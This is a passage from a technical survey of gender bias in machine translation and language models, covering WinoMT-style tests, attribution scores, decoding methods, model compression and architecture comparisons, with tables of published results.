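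Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights on a range of language tasks. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different sets of weights could produce equivalent predictions. They argued that if a model would give the same answer with different weights, the original weights do not explain that answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must consider the whole model, not only its attention weights. They also found alternative weights that left the predictions intact, but these performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the learned weights contain useful information. They tested recurrent networks, so their results do not show what a single head among hundreds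 in a Transformer contributes.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find which input words mattered, since saliency methods exist for that purpose. A later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), expected the debate to continue for some time. For gender, attention weights are best used to choose which heads to test. A test modelled on the work of Vig and colleagues could run OPUS-MT on the "she" sentence, replace the selected head's output with its output from the "he" sentence, and measure the change in the odds of *il* and *la*.

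### How much the pronoun counts

Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, used a saliency method on two large encoder-decoder models, Flan-T5 and mT0, which had further training on written instructions. The method, Integrated Gradients, moves the input vectors step by step from a neutral starting point x′ to their real values x and averages the gradient of the output F along the way:

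score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ

The team combined these scores into one figure for the influence of the English pronoun on the translated occupation. These are the averages for Spanish:

| Person in the sentence | Flan-T5: pronoun score | Flan-T5: correct gender | mT0: pronoun score | mT0: correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, occupation associated with men | 0.174 | 39% | 0.201 | 12% |
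| Woman, occupation associated with women | 0.161 | 76% | 0.203 | 37% |
| Man, occupation associated with women | 0.150 | 80% | 0.177 | 86% |
| Man, occupation associated with men | 0.162 | 95% | 0.189 | 94% |

Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the models overlook the pronoun when they misgender someone. Their main evidence is a 14% difference in the pronoun score between correct and wrong translations about women, with no such consistent difference for men. According to the article's text, the score was lower in the wrong translations, but under the sign definition in the note accompanying the figures, it would be higher.

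mT0 has higher pronoun scores for women than for men but much lower accuracy for women, so the table does not support the simple explanation that the model ignores the pronoun. The final score has no sign, so it cannot show whether "she" pushed the model towards the feminine or the masculine. A high score beside a wrong translation could mean that the pronoun had a strong effect but the model's prior was stronger.

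The scores also concern the whole occupation word, not only its gender. In English-to-French speech translation, Conti and colleagues found that maps of what made a model choose a word correlated at only 0.33 with maps of what made it choose one gender over the other. Comparing *mecánico* with *mecánica* would better test whether the model overlooked "she".

Even so, the scores proved useful for choosing examples. Attanasio and colleagues took four sentences from those with the lowest pronoun scores, translated them by hand and placed them in Flan-T5's prompt. Accuracy in Spanish rose from 65.1% to 72.2%, compared with 68.9% for four randomly chosen examples. In German, the low-scoring examples raised accuracy from 67.5% to 69.8% but widened the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Random examples made no difference to German accuracy. The low-scoring sentences may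 have helped because they show the model how to use a pronoun it tends to neglect, or they may have been more informative for another reason, such as the occupations they contained. In one case, Flan-T5 had translated "clerk" as *secretario* but switched to *empleada* once a clerk appeared in the examples, correcting both the word and its gender.

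## Controlled translation tests

The sentences about librarians and mechanics in the attention studies come from WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky and colleagues released in 2019. It was the first large-scale test of gender bias in machine translation, and most later tests use its sentences, its scoring method or both.

### How WinoMT works

WinoMT consists of 3,888 English sentences from two older tests of whether software can tell whom a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence, such as "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful", mentions two people by their occupations and uses a pronoun for one of them. That person is a man in 1,826 sentences and a woman in 1,822, and the other 240 are neutral. American labour statistics determine which occupations count as stereotypically male or female, and the set has equal numbers of sentences that follow the stereotype and sentences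 that go against it.

The scoring doesn't need a human translation for comparison. After the system translates every sentence, an alignment program matches words between the two versions to find the translation of "housekeeper". A language-specific program then identifies the gender from the article or the word's ending. In Arabic, for example, a single letter at the end of the noun marks the feminine. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which this gender matches the one in the English sentence. Two further scores measure bias: the gap between results for men and for women, and the gap between results for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

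These are the accuracies of four commercial services in 2019, in per cent:

| From English into | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59.4 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 48.6 |
| French | 63.6 | 44.7 | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| Spanish | 53.1 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 46.6 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 41.3 | – | 28.9 |
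| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 37.3 |

Every service did better on stereotypical sentences in every language, and all but one of the 31 results were better for men. The exception was Microsoft's German translation, which showed no gap between men and women but still had a large gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

A system that used masculine forms for everyone would score 47%, but nearly half of the results are lower. Biased choices alone are unlikely to produce such low scores. The scoring also counts a sentence as wrong when the software can't identify a gender because the translation is garbled, the alignment failed or the form is the same for both genders. For instance, French and Italian *l'* can precede a noun of either gender, and the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker are spelled identically.

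To check the scoring, two native speakers marked the person's gender in samples of 100 translations. The software's labels matched theirs in 87% of cases on average, and the two speakers agreed with each other in 90%. The method is therefore accurate enough to detect gaps of 20 points, but not to rank two systems that differ by one or two.

Stanovsky and colleagues also added "handsome" before the occupation nouns for men and "pretty" before those for women. Google's accuracy rose by 10.4 points in Spanish, 11.2 in Russian and 4.5 in Ukrainian. For example, Google's system had translated a baker referred to as "she" as *el panadero*, but it used *la panadera* when "pretty" was added. The system could therefore write the feminine noun, but a stereotyped adjective next to the noun influenced it more than a pronoun later in the sentence.

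### Minimal pairs

Suppose a test has 100 sentences, half about women and half about men, and that half of each group match the stereotype. Without using the pronoun, a translator would get 50 right by always following the stereotype or always writing the masculine, and would average 50 by choosing a gender at random.

Separate scores for each group would expose these extreme cases, but real systems mix the default, the stereotype and some use of the cue. In 2025, Manna and colleagues therefore proposed minimal pair accuracy. They matched 1,584 WinoMT sentences with copies in which only the pronoun's gender differs, and counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the occupation the right gender both times:

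minimal pair accuracy = pairs with both versions correct / all pairs

The translator that follows stereotypes and the one that always uses the masculine both score 0%, while the one that chooses gender at random scores about 25%. The table gives the results for English to Italian. The results for the first three models, all encoder-decoders, date from 2025. Manna and colleagues added the three decoder-only models in 2026. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

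| Model | Stereotypical sentences correct | Anti-stereotypical sentences correct | Both versions correct | Only one version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 55.7% | 34.2% | 6.1% | 78% |
| NLLB-200 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 30.2% | 62% |
| mBART | 76.6% | 54.0% | 38.5% | 54% |
| Llama 2 | 64.8% | 40.1% | 13.1% | 79% |
| TowerBase | 65.2% | 36.6% | 12.3% | 77% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.9% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 52% |

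OPUS-MT gets 34% of the anti-stereotypical sentences right, but in most of those cases it gets the stereotypical version wrong, so it has probably written the same gender in both rather than used the pronoun. If its successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 19% of pairs (0.557 × 0.342), three times the actual figure. The same calculation gives 41% for mBART and 38% for TowerInstruct, close to their actual results.

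When a model translates both versions correctly, the occupation is more often associated with women. All three encoder-decoders translated "librarian" correctly as both *la bibliotecaria* and *il bibliotecario*, but none wrote *la meccanica* for a female mechanic. The exception is TowerInstruct, whose correct pairs are split almost equally between occupations associated with women and with men.

On the full WinoMT set, TowerInstruct was more accurate than TowerBase for women (52.0% compared with 22.6%) but less accurate for men (72.9% compared with 78.4%). The overall scores slightly understate the accuracy of all six models. They agree with the separate scores for men and women only if all 240 neutral sentences count as wrong, which caps the overall score at about 94%.

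### Encoder-decoder against decoder-only

Neither design has a clear advantage in these results. Minimal pair accuracy ranges from 6% to 38% among the encoder-decoders and from 12% to 37% among the decoder-only models. The best encoder-decoder, mBART, has less than a tenth as many parameters as TowerInstruct.

Training made a much larger difference than design. TowerBase and TowerInstruct have the same architecture and size, but TowerInstruct's further training on translation instructions tripled the minimal pair accuracy. Training also differed among the encoder-decoders. OPUS-MT was trained only on English–Italian translations, while mBART first learned to repair damaged text in many languages. A fair comparison of the designs would need two models of equal size trained on the same text, but these six differ in much more than design.

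Llama 2 is an old model, from 2023. All three decoder-only models have only 7 billion parameters, and the results cover a single language pair. The prompts contained no examples, which may have put Llama 2 and TowerBase at a disadvantage because neither had been trained to follow instructions.

In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) translated English into Catalan and Spanish with three decoder-only models of 6 to 7 billion parameters that had no instruction training. Their prompts included five example translations. They compared these models with Google Translate and with encoder-decoders such as NLLB-200. The decoder-only models translated worse overall and were more biased. In sentences with no gender cue, all the systems used masculine terms in roughly 75–94% of cases.

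That result is some evidence against the decoder-only models of the time, but again it doesn't isolate the effect of the design. One of them was Llama 2, whose developers say it isn't intended for languages other than English. With the chat version of Llama 2, a better prompt raised WinoMT accuracy by about 12 points in both languages, which removed much of the gap. A decoder-only model's score therefore depends partly on how the researchers word the request, unlike a conventional translation model's.

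### Cues that leave no doubt

A model can fail a WinoMT sentence because it attaches the pronoun to the wrong person. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2021) rules out this cause. It uses a small grammar to generate sentences such as "My sister is a carpenter" and "That nurse is a funny man", in which the gendered word can only refer to the person with the occupation. The gendered words include twelve for each gender, among them pronouns and family terms.

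A 2021 test used OPUS-MT and M2M-100, a multilingual encoder-decoder, to translate sentences about people's occupations into 20 languages. The version of M2M-100 with 1.2 billion parameters gave the occupation the right gender in 73% of sentences in German, its best language, and 44% in Urdu, its worst. It was more accurate for men than for women in every language. For women, accuracy was around 40% in most languages and exceeded 50% only in Serbian. Accuracy fell more for women in occupations associated with men than for men in occupations associated with women.

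Models therefore make many of these errors even when the sentence doesn't require them to choose between two people. The cue is often a common noun such as "mother", so the problem isn't limited to pronouns.

Unlike WinoMT, this test separates wrong answers from inconclusive ones, which changes the ranking of languages. German and Italian have almost the same share of wrong genders, at 26% and 25%, although German has 73% correct and Italian only 53%. The gap in correct answers arises because 22% of the Italian results are inconclusive, compared with 1% of the German ones. Most inconclusive results came from translation errors, as when "the engineer" became *la ingeniería* ("engineering") in Spanish. Without the inconclusive sentences, German and Spanish are both about 74% correct, and Italian is 68% correct.

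### Cues in the previous sentence

In ordinary text, the only clue to a person's gender is often in an earlier sentence, which a context-aware translator also receives. In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) trained encoder-decoders on single sentences, then continued training them with the preceding English sentence joined to the input. They tested both versions on the part of MT-GenEval (Currey et al., 2022) in which only the preceding sentence shows the person's gender.

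The main test was whether the model gave a higher probability to a correct translation than to the same translation with the other gender. These are the results:

| Correct translation preferred | German, one sentence | German, with context | French, one sentence | French, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 92% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| All women | 16% | 47% | 14% | 42% |
| Women, occupation associated with women | 17% | 56% | 21% | 49% |
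| Women, occupation associated with men | 18% | 40% | 9% | 31% |

With context, scores for women rose by about 30 points, but the models still preferred the masculine in most cases. The gap between the two kinds of occupation grew from almost nothing to 16 points in German and from 13 to 18 in French. Gete and Etchegoyhen conclude that context can weaken the masculine default while maintaining or increasing stereotyping.

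The German result supports this better than the French one. In French, the odds of a correct preference rose about 3.6-fold for occupations associated with women and 4.7-fold for those associated with men. By that measure, the context had at least as much effect in the second group, which started from a lower level. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 150 sentences, so a change of five or six points in the gap could be due to chance.

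When the models translated freely, the gains were smaller. With context, 23% of the German and 30% of the French translations about women used the correct forms and no incorrect ones, up from 5% and 9%.

Context can also increase gender bias when it contains no information about gender. Gete and Etchegoyhen gave a Basque-to-Spanish model sentences from parliamentary debates, each with the preceding Basque sentence, which contained no gender cue. The model's accuracy rose from 90% to 98% for masculine references and fell from 10% to 2% for feminine ones. Overall accuracy stayed at 50%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the change.

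The researchers suspected that the extra parliamentary sentence made the political subject more obvious, and that the model had learned to expect men in politics. When they replaced it with a sentence from a TED talk that also gave no information about the person's gender, accuracy for feminine references rose back to 12%, which supports their explanation.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) reports more recent MT-GenEval scores for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open decoder-only model from Google. Averaged over eight languages, the model translated 47.0% of sentences correctly when it saw each sentence alone and had to guess the gender. This rose to 67.5% with the surrounding paragraph and 72.9% with an explicit instruction. When the model wrote its own instruction from the paragraph before translating, it scored only 60.7%, so some of the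 information about gender was lost in that step.

In another part of the test, the sentence itself indicates the person's gender. Gemma scored 59.2% on these sentences, and 65.2% when the prompt also stated the gender. This small gain could mean that Gemma often fails to use even a direct statement, but the scoring method probably caused some of the remaining errors. A translation is marked wrong if it contains any word found only in the reference translation for the other gender. One French translation failed because it had *le 17 mars* where the reference had *du 17 mars*, and the software counted *le* as a masculine marker.

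The test's official scoring has the opposite weakness, because it accepts any translation without a wrongly gendered word. An empty translation scores 100%, and untranslated English scores at least 91%. Merx and colleagues therefore also required a correctly gendered word, which lowered Gemma 3's score from 72.8% to 59.2%. Neither figure can be compared with WinoMT accuracy. The averages also combine men and women, so they don't show whether the errors mainly affect women. The scores date from June 2026, but Gemma 3 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

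### Sentences without a cue

Manna and colleagues' neutral set, a 2026 version of WinoMT with "they" as the pronoun, measures the masculine default directly. After instruction training, the masculine share fell from about 85% to 75%, so the odds of a masculine form dropped from about 6:1 to 3:1.

The results leave out translations in which the software found no gender. On the ordinary WinoMT sentences, this happened for 9% of Llama 2's translations and 13% of TowerInstruct's. Some of these may be neutral wordings and others mistakes. Manna and colleagues did not report encoder-decoder results on the neutral set, so their results don't show which design has the stronger default.

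A single translation per sentence also hides how certain the model was. In 2025, Staliūnaitė and colleagues proposed measuring that certainty. A good model, they argue, should be confident when the source shows the gender and uncertain when it doesn't. Their score measures how much the 128 sampled translations of a sentence differ:

H = average over translations y of −log(average similarity of y to all the samples)

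If all the translations are identical, H is zero. The team then compares sentences that have a cue with versions that use "they":

ΔH = (H with cue − H without cue) / average of the two

A negative value is the desired result. OPUS-MT had values of 0.09 in Spanish and 0.20 in French, but −0.10 in Ukrainian and −0.08 in Russian. The Spanish and French models translated better and had higher gender accuracy, yet they were more certain when the gender was unknown.

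OPUS-MT's Spanish translations of "mechanic" show how this can happen. Uncertainty should be high when the pronoun is "they", which leaves the mechanic's gender open, and low when it is "she". But with "they" the translations were always masculine, so the uncertainty is zero if only the noun's gender counts. With "she", a third were feminine, which gives 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of one bit for an even split.

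The proposed score compares whole sentences, so it is also affected by differences unrelated to gender. In Ukrainian, every sampled translation of the "they" sentence had a masculine mechanic, but H was 2.38, compared with 0.74 in Spanish. The negative values for Ukrainian and Russian may therefore partly reflect varied wording. The team also calculated a version based only on the noun's gender, but preferred the broader one because verbs can also show gender.

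Staliūnaitė and colleagues treat equal probabilities for the two genders as the ideal. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) instead uses the proportions of women and men in each occupation in the Basque Country, as of July 2025. Its main test is a Basque version of WinoMT with 1,827 sentences, which the researchers corrected and adapted to local life. Basque pronouns have no gender, so these sentences don't show whether the person is a man or a woman.

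For translation into Spanish, the proportion of feminine forms for each occupation correlated with the proportion of women in it at 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.44 for NLLB-200, 0.39 for Google Translate, 0.26 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder from 2022, came close to GPT-5, the highest of the large language models tested. But a high correlation is not clearly good, since a model that associates nurses with women and mechanics with men will also match labour statistics. A model could also use mostly masculine forms for every occupation and still score well if it used slightly fewer of them for occupations with more women.

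A second measure shows the default to masculine forms. It divides the share of masculine forms by the share of men in the occupation and subtracts one, so zero means a perfect match. Housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, scored 23.4 in Spanish, which implies roughly 85% of the translations were masculine. The conversion is approximate, since the published score for cashiers would imply a masculine share slightly above 100%. The highest consistent feminine score was 0.18, for nurses.

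That contrast exaggerates the difference, although the masculine preference is real. The two scores are not on a comparable scale, because the measure has a low maximum for occupations in which most workers are women. If 85% of the workers are women, a model that wrote only feminine forms would score just 0.18.

The same study also tested translation into Basque, which does not require a choice of gender. It compared the quality of translations from 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version. Most differences were tiny. Five of the 60 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three, and those five did not all favour the same gender. The bias in these systems therefore appears mainly when the output language requires that choice, and there is little sign that they interpret sentences about women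 less accurately.

### Templates and natural sentences

WinoMT's sentences are artificial. They repeat a few patterns, almost always name two occupations, and often place the pronoun after the noun, where it is harder for a system to use. That makes them good for controlled comparisons but a poor guide to how often errors happen in ordinary text. Stanovsky and colleagues also warned that systems could easily learn to pass the test without becoming less biased elsewhere.

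*ConGA* (2026) uses English sentences from TED talks instead. A linguist marked each person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked the gendered words in the Italian translations by mBART and TowerInstruct. When the English was ambiguous and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times (86% masculine), and mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times (88%). These shares are as high as in most of the template tests.

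Where the English did show the gender, the results were much better than on WinoMT. TowerInstruct used masculine forms for a woman in 8 of the 112 cases in which the Italian gave her a gender, and mBART did so in 25 of 113. On WinoMT, their accuracy for women was 52% and 47%. Part of the difference comes from the counting, because *ConGA* excludes people without a matching gendered word in the Italian. But natural sentences also contain easier cues, such as the word "women", and many don't mention the person's occupation. The very high error rates for explicit cues therefore carry over to natural text less than the masculine default does.

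Reading the translations by hand also reveals errors that scoring a single noun would miss. In "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct translated "dry" with the feminine *asciutta* and "nice" with the masculine *bravo*, although both describe the same person.

Automatic scoring is especially error-prone for languages in which a masculine noun can be the normal word for a woman. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that the feminine form of the Russian word for "doctor" is considered rude, so speakers use the masculine for women too and may show gender only in the verb. OPUS-MT sometimes did this, combining a masculine noun for "courier" with a feminine verb. A program that checks only the noun counts such a sentence as an error, which may partly explain why Russian has scored so low since 2019. The stereotypes in these tests also come from American statistics and may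 not hold for speakers of other languages.

Nearly all these tests accept only masculine and feminine answers, so a neutral wording such as "the person who cleans" would probably earn no credit. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) instead asks language models for gender-neutral translations of sentences that contain no gender cue. The models were better at recognising that a sentence was neutral than at translating it neutrally. Larger models generally did better, but results also varied with the language and the wording of the prompt.

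## Experiments on search, speed and architecture

To isolate other causes of bias, several teams have kept the training text fixed and changed only how a system picks words from its probabilities, how engineers make it faster or smaller, or whether several languages share one encoder.

### Search or sampling

In theory, greedy and beam search exaggerate whatever skew a model has learned. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, using a convolutional encoder-decoder, a design older than the Transformer, to translate German into English. They measured recall, the share of the human translators' uses of a word that the system reproduced. Recall was 0.35 for "she" and 0.33 for "her" with random sampling, but 0.04 and 0.02 with beam search. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often, and never did the reverse.

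This comparison is seriously flawed because the two models received different amounts of training. The team wanted both systems to have the same overall quality, a BLEU score of 16.2, but sampling lowers a fully trained model's score by about 14 points. They therefore sampled from a fully trained model and weakened the beam-search model by stopping its training after a third of one pass through the training text. A network that has seen so little text may have learned that "he" is common without having learned to connect the German *sie* with "she", and it would then miss "she" under any method of choosing words. The gap between 0.35 and 0.04 combines the effects of search and training, and the experiment can't separate them.

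Roberts and colleagues also decoded fully trained models in both ways, which is a fairer test. In translation from German and French into English, beam search lowered the share of feminine pronouns. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely words even likelier, did the same. In translation into German, the feminine share rose. *Sie* can mean "she", "they" or "you", so it is more common in the training text than *er* ("he"). Search therefore favoured the more frequent pronoun, regardless of gender, as the theory predicts. But the team counted pronouns across the output without checking each one against its source, and counted every *sie* as feminine even if it meant "they". The counts therefore don't measure how often search misgenders someone.

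### Better translations further down the list

Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) found in *First the Worst* that a wider beam did not recover good translations that a narrower beam might have missed. When they widened the beam of an English-to-German Transformer from 4 candidates to 20, accuracy on WinoMT fell from 60.1% to 59.0%. Accuracy also fell slightly for Spanish and Hebrew.

They then added candidates that differed in gender. A program took the model's best translation and listed the alternative form of each gendered word, such as *la* for *el* and *médica* for *médico*. The same model scored the combinations. A separate reranking step could then pick the candidate whose noun matched the English pronoun in gender, using the model's probabilities only to break ties.

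| WinoMT accuracy, from English | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 4 candidates | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| With gender variants added | 59.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| With reranking | 66.5% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| With both | 77.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| With both, 20 candidates | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |

The second row best shows the cause of the errors. Even with *la médica* available as a candidate, choosing the most probable translation gave almost the same accuracy as before. The errors arose because the model assigned higher probability to the wrong gender, not because beam search missed a more probable translation.

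Reranking helps because it adds a rule from outside the model. The figures in the table rely on WinoMT's labels, which mark the person the pronoun refers to. When another program identified that person instead, accuracy with 20 candidates was still 81.8% in German, 63.5% in Spanish and 62.8% in Hebrew, with almost no change in BLEU on ordinary text. The rule can also use information that is not in the sentence. For example, a user who knows that Calderon is a woman can have the system choose the German *die* over *der* for "who" in a news sentence about "Calderon, who had led polls".

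A reranker can only choose from the translations the model produces. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that OPUS-MT produced no feminine form of "mechanic" in Russian, even when the English sentence used "she". Saunders and colleagues had the same problem with gender-neutral language. They had to add a translation with placeholders for neutral endings to each list of candidates by hand, and the reranker then chose it in 92% of cases.

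Some newer systems sample many translations and use an automatic quality metric to pick one. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), a study of such metrics, tried this with TowerInstruct on gender-ambiguous sentences, sampling 50 translations of each. With greedy search, the output matched the masculine reference translation more often than the feminine one by 45.7 points, averaged over six languages. Choosing among the samples with one metric widened this gap to 46.8 points, and another metric narrowed it to 43.5. Both changes are small compared with the gap under greedy search. However, *FairQE* (2026) reports that, for most language pairs, all the existing metrics it tested scored masculine translations higher when the source had no gender cue. It is still unknown whether a more extensive search would make this skew matter more, a question *When is more search useful?* (2026) leaves to future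 work.

### Sampling in language models

Sheng and colleagues compared search with sampling in GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, three models that continue a prompt. They found that beam search was the least biased method, which seems to contradict the results of Roberts and colleagues. On a version of Bordia and Bowman's word-association score, GPT-2 averaged 1.90 with beam search, 1.91 with greedy search and 2.00 with two kinds of sampling.

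Sheng and colleagues themselves noted that beam search produced text so monotonous that the measures had little to detect. In one set of outputs, GPT-2 used 845 different words with beam search and 3,443 with nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest group of words that together reach a set probability. XLNet's beam-search continuation of one prompt was "Raven is known for her work." A richer vocabulary contains more rare words, and their noisy scores raise the average. The score also ignores which gender a model chooses for a person, so it cannot be evidence against a result about "she" and "he". Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues later found in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) that sampling settings alone change fairness scores significantly, and that the more diverse text was also more negative.

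Most current chatbots no longer use beam search, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), so it matters less for them than the choice between greedy search and sampling. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder-only model, write stories about people in 60 occupations. The main character was a woman in 78.6% of the sampled stories and 81.7% of the greedy ones, so greedy search slightly increased the female majority. For most occupations, the model probably chose the same gender almost every time even when sampling, which left little for greedy search to amplify.

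Che and colleagues found much larger effects in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in several at each step. The usual sampler for one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank but keeps only the words with the highest probabilities. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, the sampler is more likely to discard "she" than "he" and draw again. The team estimates that this multiplies the odds of the more likely pronoun by about 2.3, which in this example lowers the chance of "she" from 40% to 22%.

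The order in which LLaDA fills the blanks separately affects the character's gender. The sampler starts with the words that the model is most confident about, and these tend to suit a male character. Che and colleagues took stories in which the model was about equally likely to choose a man or a woman, began them in different orders and finished them all in the same random order. The character was a man in 69% of the stories that began with the most confident words and 49% of those that began in random order.

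This second effect probably explains the article's most striking example, in which LLaDA gave a female manager a probability of 66% but its usual sampler wrote one in only 21% of stories. Favouring the likelier pronoun would instead have produced more women.

Faster generation made the skew worse. When LLaDA filled four blanks at a time instead of one, the share of men in the evenly split stories rose from 55% to 80%. Drawing the pronoun first and writing the story around it kept that share at 51–52%, even at the higher speed.

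### Making a translator faster

Companies that run translation services have strong reasons to speed up their models, and they usually check the result with BLEU. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) examined whether this check misses an increase in gender bias. They built a test called SimpleGEN from templates like those of Renduchintala and Williams, which make the person's gender unambiguous, as in "My sister is a physician". It covers 18 occupations and has 1,332 sentences that follow the stereotype and 1,332 that go against it. They used a dictionary of Spanish and German job titles to classify each translation as correct, incorrect or inconclusive.

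The team trained Transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers, then tried four ways to save time:

- Greedy search replaces beam search with five candidates.
- A shallow decoder has fewer layers, for example two. Decoder layers are costly because they run again for every output word. Some versions add encoder layers to compensate.
- Averaged attention replaces the decoder's self-attention with a plain average of the earlier words, so the model no longer calculates a weight for each one.
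- Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, here in 8 bits.

These are the results for English to German, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Time (s) | BLEU | Women, jobs associated with men | Women, jobs associated with women | Men, jobs associated with women | Men, jobs associated with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,653 | 27.2 | 31.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 74.2 |
| Greedy search | 2,505 | 26.7 | 29.7 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 73.5 |
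| Averaged attention | 2,600 | 27.1 | 23.9 | 58.0 | 47.4 | 75.3 |
| 10 encoder and 2 decoder layers | 1,961 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 57.7 | 46.7 | 73.8 |
| 8-bit numbers | 2,205 | 26.1 | 24.6 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 71.3 |
| Methods combined | 733 | 24.7 | 14.8 | 46.3 | 36.7 | 70.3 |

Combining the methods cut the time by 80% and BLEU by 9%, but accuracy for women in jobs associated with men fell by 53%. This was a loss of 16.8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for men in the same jobs, so the large relative fall was not just the result of a low starting figure. In Spanish, BLEU fell by 6% and accuracy for the same group of women fell from 41.7% to 29.5%.

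In German, accuracy fell by 15.6 points for men in jobs associated with women, almost as much as for women in jobs associated with men. A stronger masculine default cannot explain the drop for men, so the faster model seems to rely more on stereotypes. Accuracy also fell by 11.2 points for women in jobs associated with women, which stereotypes cannot explain. The table counts only correct answers, so some of these losses may come from unrecognisable nouns rather than wrong genders.

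Averaged attention is the clearest example of how poorly BLEU reflects gender errors. It lowered BLEU by only 0.1 points but reduced accuracy by a quarter for women in jobs associated with men. One possible reason is that self-attention lets the decoder give extra weight to *Schwester* ("sister") when it writes the German for "physician", whereas a plain average weights every word equally. The decoder can still use "sister" in the English sentence through cross-attention, which may have limited the damage.

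Greedy search reduced accuracy comparatively little. At worst, it lowered accuracy by six points for women in jobs associated with women, and in Spanish it slightly raised accuracy for women in jobs associated with men, from 41.7% to 42.8%. This is compatible with the findings of Roberts and colleagues, who compared search, including greedy search, with random sampling, whereas Renduchintala and colleagues compared only greedy search with a five-candidate beam. Saunders and colleagues saw little change between 4 candidates and 20, so the width of the beam appears to matter much less than whether the model searches for the most probable output or samples at random.

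### Compressing larger models

The German model lost seven points for women in jobs associated with men when its numbers shrank to 8 bits. A much larger encoder-decoder hardly suffered. Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, compressed the version of M2M-100 with 12 billion parameters and ran WinoMT in ten languages. They measured the gender gap as

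ψ = (F_m − F_f) / (F_m + F_f)

where F_m and F_f are the F1 scores for men and women. An F1 score is high only if the system finds most of the people of that gender and seldom uses the gender wrongly. The original model had a ψ of 17.4%, which corresponds to a score for men about 1.4 times the score for women. With 8-bit numbers, ψ was 18.2%, and average BLEU fell by less than 1%.

Pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, did more damage. Removing 30% of the weights raised ψ to 21.7% and lowered BLEU by 7%. Removing 45% raised ψ to 29.0%, or a score for men about 1.8 times that for women, but lowered BLEU by a third. The milder pruning is more worrying because it greatly increased the gender gap for languages such as French and German while BLEU stayed almost the same. The team did not train the pruned models further, although engineers often do this to repair such damage.

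In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested quantization in four newer decoder-only models. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences tended to grow while overall accuracy fell, so accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences must have fallen further than overall accuracy.

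The effect varied greatly between models. Another test uses questions that the accompanying text does not answer and measures how much a model relies on stereotypes about gender, race and religion. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 3.8 to between 5.3 and 5.9 when its weights were reduced to 8 bits, and to 13.0 at 3 bits. Qwen2.5-14B stayed at 2.2 under the same 3-bit method. The 3-bit Llama also lost about 20 points on a test of general knowledge, so its increase in stereotyping accompanied a broad decline.

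The result also depends on how bias is measured. When Marcuzzi and colleagues compared the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the same 3-bit Llama looked less biased than the original. It gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 67% of pairs, compared with 73% for the original. This may be because a damaged model distinguishes less sharply between any two sentences. None of these tests involved translation.

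### One encoder or several

Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, compared translation systems that differ in how much of the model the languages share. One system used a single encoder and decoder for every language, another had a separate encoder and decoder for each language, and a set of bilingual models each handled one language pair. Both multilingual systems learned from the same text in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian, while each bilingual model learned only from the part for its own pair.

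| WinoMT accuracy, from English | German | Spanish | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per language pair | 64.1% | 46.0% | 42.2% | 35.5% |
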